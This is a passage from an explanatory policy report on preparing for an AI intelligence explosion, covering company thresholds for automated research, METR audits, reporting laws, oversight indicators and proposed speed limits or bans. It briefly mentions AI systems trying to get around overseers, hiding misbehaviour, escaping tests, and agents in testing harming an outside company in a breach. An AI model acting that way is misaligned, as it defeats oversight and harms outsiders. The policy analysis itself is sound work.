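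They want governments to start now because laws and institutions can take years to build. In their example from biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads on its own, whereas factories have to make a vaccine and health workers have to give it to one person at a time. AI can do less to speed up those steps, so the factories and supply chains have to exist beforehand. Governments could prepare other measures now and use them only if evidence of an explosion appears, which would reduce the harm from a false alarm.

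Governments could monitor AI development by requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, and any incidents involving AI systems they use internally. Companies could also report how they divide research spending among staff, chips for experiments, and chips for running AI workers. Economists need those figures to estimate r, the returns to research effort, and to find out whether a shortage of experiments would stop an acceleration. Governments could go further and station independent inspectors inside AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

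To slow or steer an intelligence explosion, governments could make companies show that their monitoring works before they expand automated research, or limit how much AI's abilities may increase in a given period. They could agree with data centres on how to pause particular research jobs, and require companies to run risky tests on computers with no connection to the internet. The paper also suggests war games, tools for checking whether countries keep their agreements, and subsidies for safety research.

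Preparing society includes writing emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI. Chan and colleagues also want better medical defences against AI-designed pathogens. To keep governments from abusing AI, they suggest giving citizens timely access to systems that can help them detect and challenge unlawful uses.

### Anthropic's threshold

AI companies already have policies that are supposed to warn them when AI starts to transform their research. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company reaches its threshold for automated research if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and further acceleration is likely.

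Doubling the pace of progress means making two normal years of progress in one. If a normal year multiplies effective compute (chips times software efficiency) by 9, a year at the threshold multiplies it by 81. Doubling the pace is harder than doubling researchers' productivity.

Anthropic reported in August that it was still below this threshold. METR reviewed the report and agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. In November, writing about METR's later assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had now crossed it.

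According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its general pace of progress, not on what its current models had done. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed.

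Counting forecasts is sensible because the research behind an acceleration is already finished by the time benchmark scores show it. But outsiders can't check them. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions. Zinner reports that Anthropic has told investors it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it occurred. If the company with the best access to the data can miss an acceleration, governments shouldn't rely on hearing about the next one in time.

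Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and more thorough tests of its models' behaviour. Outside review is compulsory if a risk report covers a model above the threshold and its redactions would keep readers from judging the risk themselves.

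The policy also lists stricter measures for the whole industry, including internal controls that not even a chief executive could get around. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these on its own. It has replaced its old commitment to pause with some conditional promises. For example, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a capable model, it will delay development as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This is better than no promise, but it may never apply, because the leading companies are close in capability and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether the condition holds.

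### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI set a much higher threshold than Anthropic. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the top level for self-improvement required either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI said it would halt development at that point until it had worked out adequate safeguards. A company progressing twice as fast as before would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's speed test.

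OpenAI has since started to rewrite the framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that it did so after its Astra model came close to the framework's critical level for hacking. New monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, OpenAI also promises more secure research environments and closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning. These measures respond to hacking and to agents that escape their tests, so they would be useful even without an intelligence explosion.

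The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI development and another for AI that could fully automate any Google team working to improve AI. So all three companies treat automated research as a reason for extra caution, but they disagree about how much acceleration should trigger it.

The companies that set these thresholds are also trying to build what the thresholds warn about. The first goal OpenAI sets out in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) includes building an automated AI researcher while "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". A warning threshold can still help a company that intends to cross it, but only if crossing it changes what the company does next.

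### What the law covers

An AI model can transform research inside a company before the public knows it exists. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly addresses this by requiring large AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, and to send the state regular summaries of those assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens that deadline to 72 hours for developers it covers.

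The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Most of the Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company puts a model on the market, so it is less clear what they require for a model the company does not release.

Chan and colleagues cite all three sets of rules and conclude that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators companies must report. A company might therefore publish a long account of how it manages internal risks without saying how much of its research AI does or whether that share doubled last month.

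Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence METR couldn't publish. A subpoena could produce it soon, but would cover only one company at one time. A permanent duty to report would let officials compare companies and spot changes in pace.

### Which numbers would help

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes indicators that such a duty could use. The indicators of how much work AI does include how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, and how much of its research budget goes to computing instead of staff. Others measure whether people still understand and control the work. They include how often AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, what it may do without permission, and how often it tries to get around its overseers.

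No single indicator is enough. A company might spend a larger share of its budget on computing because AI has replaced researchers, or because experiments have become more expensive. Combinations of indicators are more informative. If AI is making more of the important decisions while reviewers are finding more defects in its work, the company has a problem whether or not research is speeding up.

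The paper also recommends that companies compare progress in safety research with progress in making AI more capable. Automation could widen the gap between the two because safety is harder to measure than capability, especially if an AI system hides its misbehaviour. Reporting only total research speed would not reveal this gap.

Companies will not want to publish figures that could help their rivals, so the paper suggests confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry totals. But totals alone could hide the most important changes. Suppose AI progress becomes ten times as fast at one company and stays the same at four others. The average speed-up is 2.8 times, which could also mean that all five companies have accelerated moderately. A regulator therefore needs each company's figures, even if the public might have to settle for the average.

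### Speed limits and bans

Some proposals would restrict AI's abilities directly. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a post in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI call for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each level. OpenAI says it put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. The proposal leaves open where the first limit should be and how a company would pass the check.

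EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is working on a framework for the pace of AI development. According to the article, the company acknowledged in its October roadmap that rules against releasing dangerous models may not be enough without a policy on the speed of development.

Others want to ban the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for such a ban in October 2025, and Hinton and Bengio signed it. The paper they co-wrote the following year recommends much less, though its proposed tools for verifying agreements would also help to enforce a ban.

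The case for banning superintelligence does not depend on an intelligence explosion. If nobody could control such a system, it would be just as dangerous whether it took thirty years of steady work or eighteen months of runaway progress to build. The explosion matters mainly for how soon a ban would have to be in place.

A ban on recursive self-improvement would target the intelligence explosion directly, but it would be hard to draft. Under Ord's broad definition, which includes AI that merely assists human researchers, it could outlaw a coding assistant that fixes a bug in training software. Under Anthropic's narrow definition, which requires full autonomy, a company could get around the ban by having an employee approve every step without really checking them. A more workable rule might limit how fast AI's abilities grow, regardless of how the company improves them.

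### Seven measures in three futures

The table compares seven measures in three possible futures: an intelligence explosion begins within a few years, AI keeps improving quickly at a steady pace, or progress slows sharply. The entries are rough judgments and assume that governments carry out each measure competently.

| Measure | Explosion within years | Fast, steady progress | Slowdown | Overall |
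|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report on internal AI research | Gives officials early warning | Brings accidents and weak oversight to light | Shows officials when they can relax other rules | Pays in all three |
| Outside auditors | Test claims that companies have strong reasons to shade | Test ordinary safety claims | Have less to do | Pays in all three, least in a slowdown |
| Incident plans | Save time when there is little to spare | Help with cyberattacks and failures | Help with ordinary failures | Pays in all three |
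| Biosecurity | Puts slow physical defences in place early | Protects against misuse and natural outbreaks | Protects mostly against natural outbreaks | Pays in all three |
| Speed limit on capability growth | Gives people more time to react | Costs little if the limit is above the normal pace | Almost never applies | Pays only in the first |
| Verified international pause, starting now | Could prevent a disaster | Buys time but delays benefits | Costs a good deal for little extra safety | Pays mainly in the first, may do harm in the others |
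| National race to superintelligence | Makes carelessness and sabotage more likely | May bring economic gains but encourages cutting corners | Wastes money on unneeded capacity | Does harm in the first, and may in the others |

Governments need reporting and audits to know what happens inside AI companies even without an intelligence explosion, as the Hugging Face break-in showed when agents that OpenAI was testing internally harmed an outside company. Some indicators, such as the share of research that AI leads, would be less useful if progress slowed, but the burden of collecting them is small compared with the harm of being caught by surprise.

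Auditors can also find mistakes unrelated to an explosion. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. A conclusion can be right even if the argument for it is weak, but when the company holds the evidence, readers can rarely tell. METR's later assessment also shows the limits of voluntary audits, since Anthropic could redact most of the best evidence. A law could let companies keep secrets from competitors while requiring auditors to show everything to a regulator.

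**Incident plans and biosecurity** build resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend even though they don't expect an explosion. The possibility of an explosion mainly affects how much to spend and how soon. A country might otherwise build extra vaccine capacity over fifteen years, but that could be too slow if AI makes viruses much easier to design within the next three.

A legal limit on the speed of AI progress would restrict companies little unless an intelligence explosion happened. Suppose effective compute grows 9-fold in a normal year, and the law allows at most 81-fold growth. At the normal pace, companies would never reach the limit. If automation made progress ten times as fast, they could reach it in about ten weeks and would then have to wait out the year. Ten normal years of progress would take five years instead of one.

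Enforcing a speed limit would be much harder. METR's analyses of data on Anthropic's acceleration gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, so Anthropic could be well below a limit of twice the normal pace or far above it. Companies would also have a reason to make their models look less capable. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity may be harder to dispute than a company's own estimate of its productivity, but a model can get better at predicting text without improving as much at research. A speed limit would need several measures and auditors who could run the tests themselves.

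Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except one it favours. An intelligence explosion would make such favouritism extremely valuable. If progress were ten times as fast, a five-week pause for everyone else would give the exempt company a lead equal to about a year of progress at today's pace. The same rule should therefore apply to every company above a certain level of capability, and officials should have to publish their reasons for any exemption. A company that believed it was treated unfairly would also need a quick way to challenge the decision, since a ruling two years later would be useless.

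Preparing for an international AI pause would involve much smaller sacrifices than starting one. Governments could now fund the verification technology that RAND recommends and decide later whether to pause. The technology would also be useful in a steady future, for enforcing narrower agreements such as a ban on giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Starting a pause today would delay new medicines and other benefits, and people whom those medicines would have saved might die.

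A pause could make a later intelligence explosion faster. If chip factories kept running for five years while companies trained no new models, those companies would have far more computing power when the pause ended, and could make years of progress in one jump. To prevent this, a pause agreement would need to limit how many chips companies accumulate or require them to restart gradually. It would also need to work well enough that the countries obeying it did not fall behind one that cheated.

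Supporters of a national AI race could object to the last row of the table because a lead would be worth most during an intelligence explosion. That may be true for the winner, but only if it can control what it has built and its rivals don't attack first. Chan and colleagues also raise the danger of such an attack. A country can still invest in AI, protect its companies from theft and train more researchers without treating second place as a catastrophe. Those policies would strengthen its economy in all three futures and leave it free to slow down if other countries agreed to do the same.
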